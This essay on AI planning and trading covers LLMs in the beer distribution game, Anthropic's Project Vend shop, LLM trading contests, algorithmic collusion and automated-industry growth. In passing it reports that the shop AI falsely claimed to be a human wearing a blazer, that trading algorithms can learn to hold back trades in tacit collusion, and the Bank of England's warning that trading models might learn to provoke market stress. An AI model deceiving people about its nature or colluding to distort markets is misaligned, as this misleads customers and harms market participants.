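Chen and colleagues describe other causes. Firms order in large batches to save on transport, and discounts make customers stock up and then stop buying. Firms that expect a shortage also order more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 100 units, and two customers each need 80. If the supplier divides its stock in proportion to orders, each gets 50. If one orders 160 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. The supplier then sees orders for 240 units when real demand is 160.

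In 2007 Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt looked for the effect in US industry data and found it in wholesaling, but generally not in retailing or in most manufacturing industries. One likely reason is that firms also smooth out predictable peaks, for example by making toys all year for Christmas.

### Language models play the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer distribution game. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill. Players can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Many players forget about beer already on its way and order it again.

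*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave all four roles to language models. In the standard version of the game, customers want 4 units a week at first and then 8. The models played 30 games of 25 weeks each, and the paper compared the models' costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Typical variation |
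|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, with extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues report that, without extra training, Qwen's costs were 77% below the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33% below. These percentages imply different average costs for the students, about 6,900 and 5,900, so the size of the advantage is a little uncertain. Students are also easy to beat. In 1989 John Sterman of MIT found that human teams had about ten times the costs of a well-chosen simple ordering rule, and companies have used software with such rules for decades.

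The models were also unreliable. Even when customers bought 4 units every week, the models' orders differed from one game to the next, and the differences grew over time and further up the chain. Having a model answer 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, because the models kept making the same mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. A spending limit worked much better. For Qwen, it cut the variation from 26% to 12% and the cost of the worst game by 45%.

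More information didn't always help either. Telling GPT-5 mini what customers were buying that week lowered its costs by about 18%, but the more advanced models did worse when they also got five weeks of history and an analysis of it. People seem to benefit more from extra data. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which letting players see one another's stock reduced the bullwhip effect but didn't eliminate it.

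The extra training in the last row of the table used one shared model that learned from all four positions. When Long and colleagues trained four separate models, each on its own position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training at all. They attribute this to each model optimizing for its own position. But their best shared model also learned from each position's own costs, so the difference may be due more to pooled experience than to goals.

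### Project Vend

The beer game leaves out prices, awkward customers and the need to find suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers on the office chat system. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

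The AI lost money over the month. Staff talked it into discounts and got it to sell tungsten cubes, a novelty item, for much less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It also claimed for a while to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and opened more machines, including some in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as this phase went on. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash and Claudius also supported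 buying onions at a price fixed months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Like the spending limit in the beer game, this prevented bad decisions without improving the model itself. Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

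In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI called Luna, with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. This should be a harder test because the customers are no longer mostly the AI company's staff.

### Walmart and Amazon

Large retailers automated much of their ordering long before language models. Walmart began linking its stores to its headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991, its Retail Link system generated orders for each store and showed suppliers live sales data, according to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025). This kind of data sharing reduces 39 to 13 in the table above, though the paper doesn't give a measured gain.

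A later Walmart project did have a proper comparison. In 2005, researchers at the University of Arkansas compared 12 stores that used radio tags to track cases of goods with 12 similar stores that didn't. The tags reduced the number of products missing from the shelves by 16%. Many of the missing products were presumably in the back room without staff knowing.

By mid-2025, Amazon had put a million robots into its warehouses. It said that a new AI model called DeepFleet would cut their travel time by 10% by routing them around one another. If the robots spent all their time travelling, they could then make 11% more trips, which is what 110,000 extra robots would add. The real gain must be smaller, because robots also wait for people to load and unload them, and the 10% is Amazon's own figure. Still, a small improvement in planning is worth a lot to a company that can apply it to a million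 robots.

### The wait for AI chips

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, but other companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC prints the most advanced processors with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to draw patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. Each processor then has to be mounted next to stacks of fast memory, which come mostly from three companies. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is called CoWoS. The package sits on a substrate, a small circuit board with many layers. The finished server needs a data centre with enough electricity.

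Demand for AI chips exceeded supply throughout 2026. Early in the year, TSMC's chief executive told investors that the company could make only about a third of the most advanced chips its customers wanted (Maruccia, *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*). TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra production. In October, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company could still use more supply and now planned three to five years ahead with its partners instead of one or two (Money Morning, *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp*, 2026).

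Ordinary parts can also delay a server. Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026) reports that in April the research firm TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments from nearly 20% to 13% because of long waits for components, even though demand was healthy. The table combines the article's figures with waiting times from elsewhere in the supply chain.

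| What a buyer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Chips that monitor a server remotely | 21–26 weeks |
| Chips that manage its power supply | 35–40 weeks |
| Chipmaking equipment | Up to 8 months |
| Circuit boards and central processors | Nearly a year |
| A large power transformer (2025) | About 2½ years |
| A new substrate factory | 2 to 4 years |

The equipment figure is from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and the transformer figure is from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The last row describes Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which announced two substrate projects in September 2026. One should start production in September 2028 and the other in June 2030, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market’s new bottleneck*. Meanwhile, Intel couldn't fully meet demand for its data-centre processors, partly because it lacked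 substrates.

Electricity can take even longer. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy said large new data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years for a connection to the grid. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI got its first large data centre running in 122 days that year, partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines. But turbines are also scarce, so not every company can do the same.

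### What a better planner could do about it

First, a better planner could order everything at the right time. A company that ordered its circuit boards, power chips and monitoring chips one after another would wait a little over two years. Ordering them all on the first day would cut the wait to one year, the time the slowest part takes. Competent buyers already do this, so a superintelligence would gain little from it.

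Better forecasting could do more to prevent shortages. The rush to build AI data centres began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to remain short of capacity for at least two more years because it has to build and equip new cleanrooms. TSMC might have avoided much of the shortage if it had predicted demand correctly in 2022 and trusted the prediction.

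A planner could also move existing capacity to where it is worth most. SemiAnalysis calculates that TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest AI processors by diverting a quarter of the advanced wafers now used for smartphones. But the extra processors would also need memory, and AI memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory. TSMC's customers would have to find that capacity, and buyers of phones and PCs would pay more.

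With enough money, one link in a supply chain can grow quickly, but the next-slowest link then becomes the limit. TSMC plans to raise its packaging capacity from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Newer chips also take longer to test, so the same testers get through fewer of them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

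Even with perfect forecasts, companies that make machines for other companies face large swings in demand. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and replaces 10 worn-out ones each year. If it needs 10% more capacity, it orders 20 machines that year, twice as many as usual. If its own sales then stop growing, it orders only about 11 the next year. These swings help explain why machine makers are slow to expand, which limits how fast the whole chain can respond. TSMC's estimate of the equipment it would need nearly doubled within six months in 2026.

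Better planning also can't shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory, which are in addition to the time it takes to design the chip. A superintelligence might redesign the factory, or design chips that need fewer of the scarce parts, but it would first have to use existing factories.

### Could a superintelligence replace prices?

A superintelligence that improves planning at one company might also be able to plan for a whole economy. Socialist economists such as Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could direct production efficiently. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could ever collect that information. Much of it is small, passing facts known only to the person on the spot, such as which truck is going home half empty.

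Hayek argued that prices get around this problem. Dourado's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* retells Hayek's best-known example, in which someone finds a valuable new use for tin. The price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it. They don't need to know why it has become scarce, and nobody has to tell them to use less.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument in two ways. Cameras, sales records and sensors can turn much local knowledge into data that a company can send to headquarters, and AI can process far more data than any human manager. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies already had a computer system that told its shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples.

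They model a firm with N sites whose headquarters can process information from only K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ (lambda), and α (alpha) is the share of that value a manager could produce without headquarters. Central control is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only five, coordination has to make each manager's effort about 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, 1.24 times is enough. Below these thresholds, central control may still be better, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

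Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also push decisions the other way, away from headquarters. A lot of know-how now sits there. If a restaurant owner with an AI model can forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, she has less reason to join one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many people get access to the best systems. In a 2023 column carried by Khaleej Times, Daron Acemoglu worried that a few large companies would control them.

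Better sensors would help. Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman checked nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops run by one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Planners today often don't know what stock they have, so a superintelligence with cameras in every warehouse could improve planning a lot before Hayek's deeper objection limited it.

Some information would stay hidden because people gain by hiding it. Suppose a planner with 1,000 AI chips wants to give them to whichever of two companies would use them best. If the chips are free, both companies will say their project is extremely valuable, and no sensor can measure what a company expects to earn from a product it hasn't built. The planner could go back to using prices by holding an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Neither company could then gain by lying, because its own bid would decide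 only whether it wins, not what it pays.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that more computing power can't solve this problem. If a buyer and a seller each know privately what something is worth to them, and it isn't certain which of them values it more, no voluntary rules can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer does, unless an outsider subsidises them. In the standard textbook case, even the best rules lose about 16% of the gains from trade. A superintelligence could beat this limit only by learning how much people privately value things, perhaps from their past behaviour. That might work quite well for groceries, but people who knew that their behaviour affected what they would be charged would have a reason to behave differently.

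A single planner might also have less information to work with. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a café manager has a stronger reason to learn what her neighbours like if she owns the café. An AI manager might not need that incentive, but investors, inventors and suppliers still would. Companies that pooled all their data on prices and capacity could break competition law, since cartels work in much the same way.

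The chip industry already has to deal with hidden information. TSMC can't easily tell whether a customer really needs all the chips it asks for, and if TSMC builds too much, it will have idle production lines. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' customers are helping to pay for its new factories and have promised to buy what the factories make, so exaggerating their needs would cost them money. This discourages customers from lying about their plans, but they can still order too much if they sincerely expect a boom that never comes.

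## Managing financial markets: what a superior trader could earn and disrupt

A machine that predicted prices better than anyone else could make a fortune, but its profits would be limited because large orders push prices against the trader who places them. The most successful fund on record, Renaissance Technologies' Medallion, earned an average of 66% a year before fees and has stayed fairly small, probably for this reason. The language models of 2025 and 2026 have mostly lost money trading.

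Finance involves more than predicting prices. Someone also has to decide which projects to fund, and markets have to keep working when many people want to sell at once. A very good forecaster might not help with either and could make crashes more likely.

### Why trading profit isn't the same as usefulness

Suppose a trader learns at 9:59 what a company will announce at 10:00. She buys a million shares at $50, the price rises to $52, and she makes $2 million that the sellers would otherwise have made. The price became accurate a minute sooner, which probably changed nobody's decision about what to build. Even so, trading firms pay a lot to act slightly sooner than others. In 2010 a company finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for data by about three thousandths of a second.

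When investors trade existing shares, the company receives nothing. It funds itself by selling new shares, borrowing or keeping its profits. An investor who funds the development of a new vaccine may earn only a small part of what the vaccine is worth to patients, so profit can understate usefulness as well as overstate it.

Some trading helps other people. A trader who buys when a pension fund has to sell in a hurry gets the fund a better price. Short sellers, who profit when a share's price falls, were among the first to question the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

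### Medallion's record

Medallion's computers look for small, repeated patterns in prices. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018 before fees, CXO Advisory reports. The average return after fees was 39% a year. The figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, and outsiders can't easily check them. The fund had no losing year before fees, though Of Dollars and Data says it lost 4% after fees in its second year. A rising stock market can't explain the record, because the fund's returns tended to move slightly against the market.

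The advantage on each trade was tiny. Robert Mercer, who later helped run Renaissance, reportedly said the firm was right about 50.75% of the time. If wins and losses are the same size, someone that accurate has about a 40% chance of losing money over 100 independent bets. Over 100,000 bets, that chance falls to about one in a million.

Nobody turned $100 into $399 million. Only employees can invest in Medallion, and large payouts each year seem to keep its size constant, according to The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*. The fund is reportedly limited to about $10 billion. If a fund that size kept growing at Medallion's rate for 25 years, it would hold more than $2,000 trillion, many times the value of all the world's shares. Long before that, it would run out of people to trade with at good prices.

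Renaissance's larger funds, which are open to outsiders and hold shares for longer, have done less well than Medallion. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that two of them gained 21.5% and 10.7% in 2016, while Medallion gained 25% despite higher fees. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the outside funds lost between about a fifth and a third. Renaissance could find excellent short-term trades, but apparently not enough of them to invest much more money that way.

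### How large orders move the price

A buyer first takes the shares on offer at the lowest price and then has to pay more to attract further sellers. A rule of thumb called the square-root law gives the rough cost of a large order:

cost = c × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number that trade on a normal day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), and c is a constant close to one.

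If a share typically moves 2% a day, buying 10% of a day's volume costs about 2% × √0.1, or 0.63%. Suppose a trader forecasts that the share is worth 0.5% more than its price. Her order would break even at about 6% of a day's volume, since 2% × √0.0625 is 0.5%. She would make the most money by buying less than half that amount. The table shows her best order for a share that trades $1 billion a day, ignoring the cost of selling later.

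| How much the forecast is worth | Break-even order, as a share of daily volume | Most profitable order | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 3% | $46,000 |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | $370,000 |
| 2% | 100% | 44% | $3 million |

Doubling the value of the forecast makes the profit eight times as large, so there is a strong incentive to build a better forecaster. But a forecast can't be worth more than the share price moves. The last row is close to perfect foresight on a typical day, and its order is so large that the formula may not hold.

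The best evidence for the law comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which examined every account that traded the liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The best-fitting power of Q/V averaged 0.489, very close to a half. The constant c averaged 0.84 across shares and 1.50 across traders, which would put the break-even order in the example between 3% and 9% of daily volume. The formula somewhat overstates the average cost, because they measured how far the price had moved by the end of each order, and the first shares in an order cost less than the last.

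Splitting the order into small pieces doesn't get around the law, since large traders already do this. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), also based on Tokyo data, argues that the effect comes from the buying itself, not from other traders guessing what the buyer knows. If that is right, a superintelligence couldn't avoid the cost by hiding its intentions, though it could still choose cheaper moments to trade.

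### What happens when analysis is nearly free

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices can't reflect everything that research could reveal. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of the research. Traders would stop doing it, prices would become less accurate, and research would become profitable again. The market settles where prices are just inaccurate enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

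In their model, a share's return has one part that research can reveal and another that nobody can know in advance. As long as some traders pay for research and others don't,

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the share of the discoverable part that the price reflects, and c is now the cost of the research. Traders' dislike of risk is a, and n is how much the discoverable part varies relative to the unknowable part. If the two parts vary equally (n = 1) and the price misses 20% of what research could reveal, cutting the cost of research to a tenth would reduce that share to about 2%.

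Grossman and Stiglitz also found that markets become thin when information is very cheap. Once everyone knows the same things, they have little reason to trade. A superintelligence available to every investor could therefore make prices very accurate and leave little profit in trading.

Lowering the cost of analysis wouldn't make all information cheap, however. Investors in Insilico can't learn whether rentosertib works through analysis alone, because somebody has to finish the trial. Part of the return would also remain unknowable, and when n is 1, that part accounts for half of the return's variation.

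The model also assumes that no single trader is large enough to affect prices. A company with the only superintelligence could earn a lot, and would have good reason to trade slowly and keep quiet. If ten rivals then acquired equally good systems, competition would remove most of the profit, even with forecasts as accurate as before. In a blog post recounted in Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that he expects successful AI strategies to stay secret for a while. Public contests could therefore miss the best systems.

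### Language models as traders

The start-up Nof1 gives language models real money to trade in a contest called Alpha Arena. In the first season, six models traded cryptocurrency futures, using borrowed money to enlarge their bets. In the next season, eight models traded tokens that track the prices of American technology shares, under four sets of rules (Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026)). HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a similar test in Hong Kong, mostly on currencies, but does not specify whether the money was real. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two larger groups of agents that their company, DXRG, ran for its users.

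| Test | Length | Money per trader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency (2025) | 17 days | $10,000 | 2 of 6 models made money; returns from +22% to −63% |
| Alpha Arena, technology shares (2025) | 2 weeks | $10,000 in each of four contests | 6 of 32 results were profitable; about a third of all the money was lost |
| DXRG, joke cryptocurrencies (2026) | 3 weeks | Users' own money | 16% of accounts made money |
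| Hong Kong, mostly currencies (2026) | 6 weeks | $100,000 | Returns from +9.9% to −15.1% |
| DXRG, cryptocurrency futures (2026) | 10 weeks | Mostly simulated | 15% of agents were ahead over one week, against 53% of human traders |

Only the last test has a human benchmark, and its traders came from a leaderboard, so they may be better than typical traders. Fees explain some of the losses. In DXRG's three-week test, users paid 2.3% on every purchase and every sale. But the second DXRG group would have lost money even without fees.

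The models' rankings change a lot from test to test. A version of DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena's first season, and a newer version came last in the Hong Kong test. Grok 4.20 won the round on technology shares with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four contests, according to the contest organiser, quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models made money in only 2 of their 28 attempts.

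Even a very good trader can lose money over such short periods. If Medallion's returns followed a bell curve with the average and variation that Cornell reported, the fund would lose money in about one 17-day period out of three. A fund with half Medallion's return relative to its risk would need about four years of results before luck became an unlikely explanation.

Testing a model on past markets gives longer records, but the model may remember what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and the true ranking was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training ended. Timing errors can also create false profits. A simple rule for trading on company news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched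 headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% when the test used each headline only after its publication and traded at the next opening price.

With these problems under control, Wang ran six models 91 times through a crash, a bear market and a rally. He looked for alpha, the part of a return that doesn't come from just holding the market or a popular type of share. No run had a statistically significant alpha. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any agent. The agents bought shares in companies with good news, but in tests of two of the models, the agents did just as well without headlines. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so stronger ones might do better.

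Forecasting company profits may be easier than beating the market. Business Standard reports that in late 2025 ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. But if the test asked whether profits would beat analysts' estimates, always answering yes might have done as well, because about three quarters of large American companies usually beat them.

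### When many traders sell together

A fund may underestimate the cost of selling if others use the same model. Suppose 100 funds each plan to sell 1% of a day's volume in a share with 2% daily volatility. Each expects its sale to lower the price by 0.2%. If they all sell at once, they sell a full day's volume and the price falls by about 2%. A fund that has borrowed to hold shares worth five times its own money then loses about 10% of that money and may have to sell more.

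In August 2007, funds that chose shares by similar statistical methods lost heavily within a few days, while the stock market as a whole moved much less. Andrew Lo and Amir Khandani of MIT concluded that one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly and pushed down the prices of shares that the other funds also owned.

Barton and colleagues give an example of herding by language models. All the accounts in DXRG's three-week test used the same model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. The paper also reports 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, but these are weaker evidence of herding because the accounts made about 100 trades every ten minutes anyway.

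Markets can also fail when traders follow different rules that interact badly. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm's program began selling about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. According to US regulators, it sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew. The futures fell more than 5% in about 13 minutes, although the square-root law would have predicted a fall of well under 1%. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how much of this "flash crash" the order caused.

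A software error ruined the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. A technician forgot to install new code on one of eight servers, so an old routine on that server kept sending orders after customers had got their shares. Knight sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. A superintelligence might well have noticed the missing update, but a faulty instruction to a more powerful system could do more damage before anyone stopped it.

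### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading programs can also keep prices inaccurate by trading less on what they know. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. For simplicity, both pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
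| Compete | 33,333 | 67 cents | $11,111 |
| Hold back | 25,000 | 50 cents | $12,500 |

Either trader could earn even more by buying 37,500 shares while the other held back, so restraint is hard to maintain. Restraint has a larger effect on the price when there are more traders. Ten competing traders would raise the price by 91 cents, but if all ten held back to maximise their joint profit, it would still rise by only 50 cents.

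In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simple learning programs can reach this kind of outcome in simulations without communicating. Each program tries different order sizes and records which were profitable. It can learn to keep its orders small in two ways. If prices clearly reveal how much others are buying, the programs learn to respond to a large order by trading aggressively, which makes large orders unprofitable. If prices are too noisy for that, a large order sometimes loses money by bad luck, and the program stops placing large orders without ever learning that they would be profitable on average.

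Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and the law might define it the same way, but prices would be just as inaccurate whatever the behaviour was called. A stronger reason for doubt is that real markets attract newcomers, who could profit by trading when the others held back. The closest real evidence comes from German petrol stations, where profit margins in local two-station markets rose only after both stations had apparently adopted pricing algorithms.

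### Safeguards and what regulators have found

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The whole stock market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes until the next day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

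Trading pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Brokers must also check orders before sending them to an exchange. Knight was already subject to this rule in 2012, but its checks didn't stop the faulty orders. Limits enforced outside the model seem safer than asking the model to be careful. In DXRG's second group, agents that calculated how far the price could move before they would be forced to close their position were forced to close 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for agents that didn't. Instructions can still help if they are specific. In Wang's tests, one rule about holding cash reduced the share of money an agent kept in stocks by 30 percentage points.

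Regulators' recent findings mostly concern possible harms. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that many firms relying on the same few models could take similar positions. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks.

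### Could better AI improve prices and investment?

A superior AI trader could benefit markets by making prices more accurate. If analysis were nearly free, investors could study thousands of small companies that analysts now ignore, and good ones might raise money more cheaply. Hayek valued prices because they convey knowledge that no single investor has, and they would then convey more of it. Fraud would probably become harder to hide too.

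Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov found that between 1960 and 2014, the share prices of large American companies became better at predicting profits several years ahead. Later research suggests that the improvement was mostly limited to large, growing companies. That fits the idea that analysts' attention is scarce. Cheap AI could extend that attention to more companies.

Directing capital to better uses could make economies much more productive. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that if China and India had spread capital and labour among their factories as efficiently as the United States did, manufacturing productivity would have been 30% to 50% higher in China and 40% to 60% higher in India. Poor information may have caused some of this gap, but subsidies, state ownership and rules that protected weak companies also kept capital in the wrong places, and better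 forecasts wouldn't remove them.

Cheaper computing hasn't obviously made finance cheaper. Philippon estimates that since the late nineteenth century, financial firms have charged about 2% a year on the money they manage or lend. Competition between AI systems might lower that figure, or firms might spend the savings from AI on trying to out-trade one another. Grossman and Stiglitz didn't try to assess whether more accurate prices would benefit society.

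An AI would also learn trading much faster than long-term investing. A program that makes daily forecasts for 1,000 shares gets about 250,000 results a year. By the rough estimate given earlier, an investor who backs a new battery material might wait twelve years to learn whether she was right. She could back many projects at once, but the first results would still arrive too late to help her choose the others.

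## Robots that build robots: how fast automated industry could double

Investors can buy more machines, but nobody can manufacture more workers to run them. If robots could do all the work of making machines, including other robots, industry could copy itself. Growth would then compound, because each new factory would help build the next ones. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

Binder thinks poor control is what holds robots back. He calculates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double about once a year, though it would take several years to reach that speed. His calculation is fairly convincing about how fast machines could make machines, but it assumes that robots can do the work and that people will allow it.

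### Three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages, beginning after AI has become much better at cognitive work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch through a phone's camera and tell each worker what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double what a worker produces, that better-run companies could triple output, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

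Ten seems too high. Far more people worldwide already do manual work than office work, so the manual workforce could hardly double. Machines would limit output too. Binder's figures imply that running every American plant every hour of the week, without stopping for maintenance, would only roughly double their output.

In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work. A network of mines, power stations and factories would build new robots, as industry does today with human help, so no single robot would need to copy itself. In the third stage, machines the size of molecules build almost anything and copy themselves much faster than factories can.

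### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first treats manufacturing as a machine for making machines. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If everything they made were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in 5.4/2.6, or about two years. (Their page gives both figures in billions. They must be trillions, because manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy that produced about $26 trillion that year.)

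Factories take time to build, and this estimate ignores wages, which are roughly half of the cost. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might make production another two to four times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that automated industry could double in about a year or less. Without the gain from better management, the doubling time would probably stay near two years.

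The second estimate starts from an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the factory's owner spreads its cost over ten years, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of it. If the number of robots doubles every year, the price of one year's robots has to cover a whole new factory. Building factories quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years for these reasons, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They trust this method less than the first.

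The time a robot takes to pay for itself can differ greatly from the time industry takes to double. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. But work is worth $30 an hour only while workers are scarce, and a million extra robots would achieve little without machine tools, steel and electricity. The six-week figure is mainly a measure of how eager companies would be to build the first robots.

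The $30,000 figure is a forecast. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-sized one. The robots would also need computing power. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), estimates that an AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could replace more than a hundred workers. The number of workers depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be a hundred times too high or too low.

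### Binder's calculation

A robot factory needs steel, the steelworks needs electricity, and the power station needs steel. Binder's method counts all of these needs at once. It has four steps:

1. He takes the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium.
2. He adds figures for the buildings and equipment that each industry holds, and for how quickly they wear out.
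3. He replaces human labour with robots and computers, which industry must also produce.
4. He finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested everything it made.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do the last step. In the fastest-growing mix, every industry grows at the same rate, g, and for each product

output = amount used up as an input + amount replacing worn-out capital + g × amount held as capital

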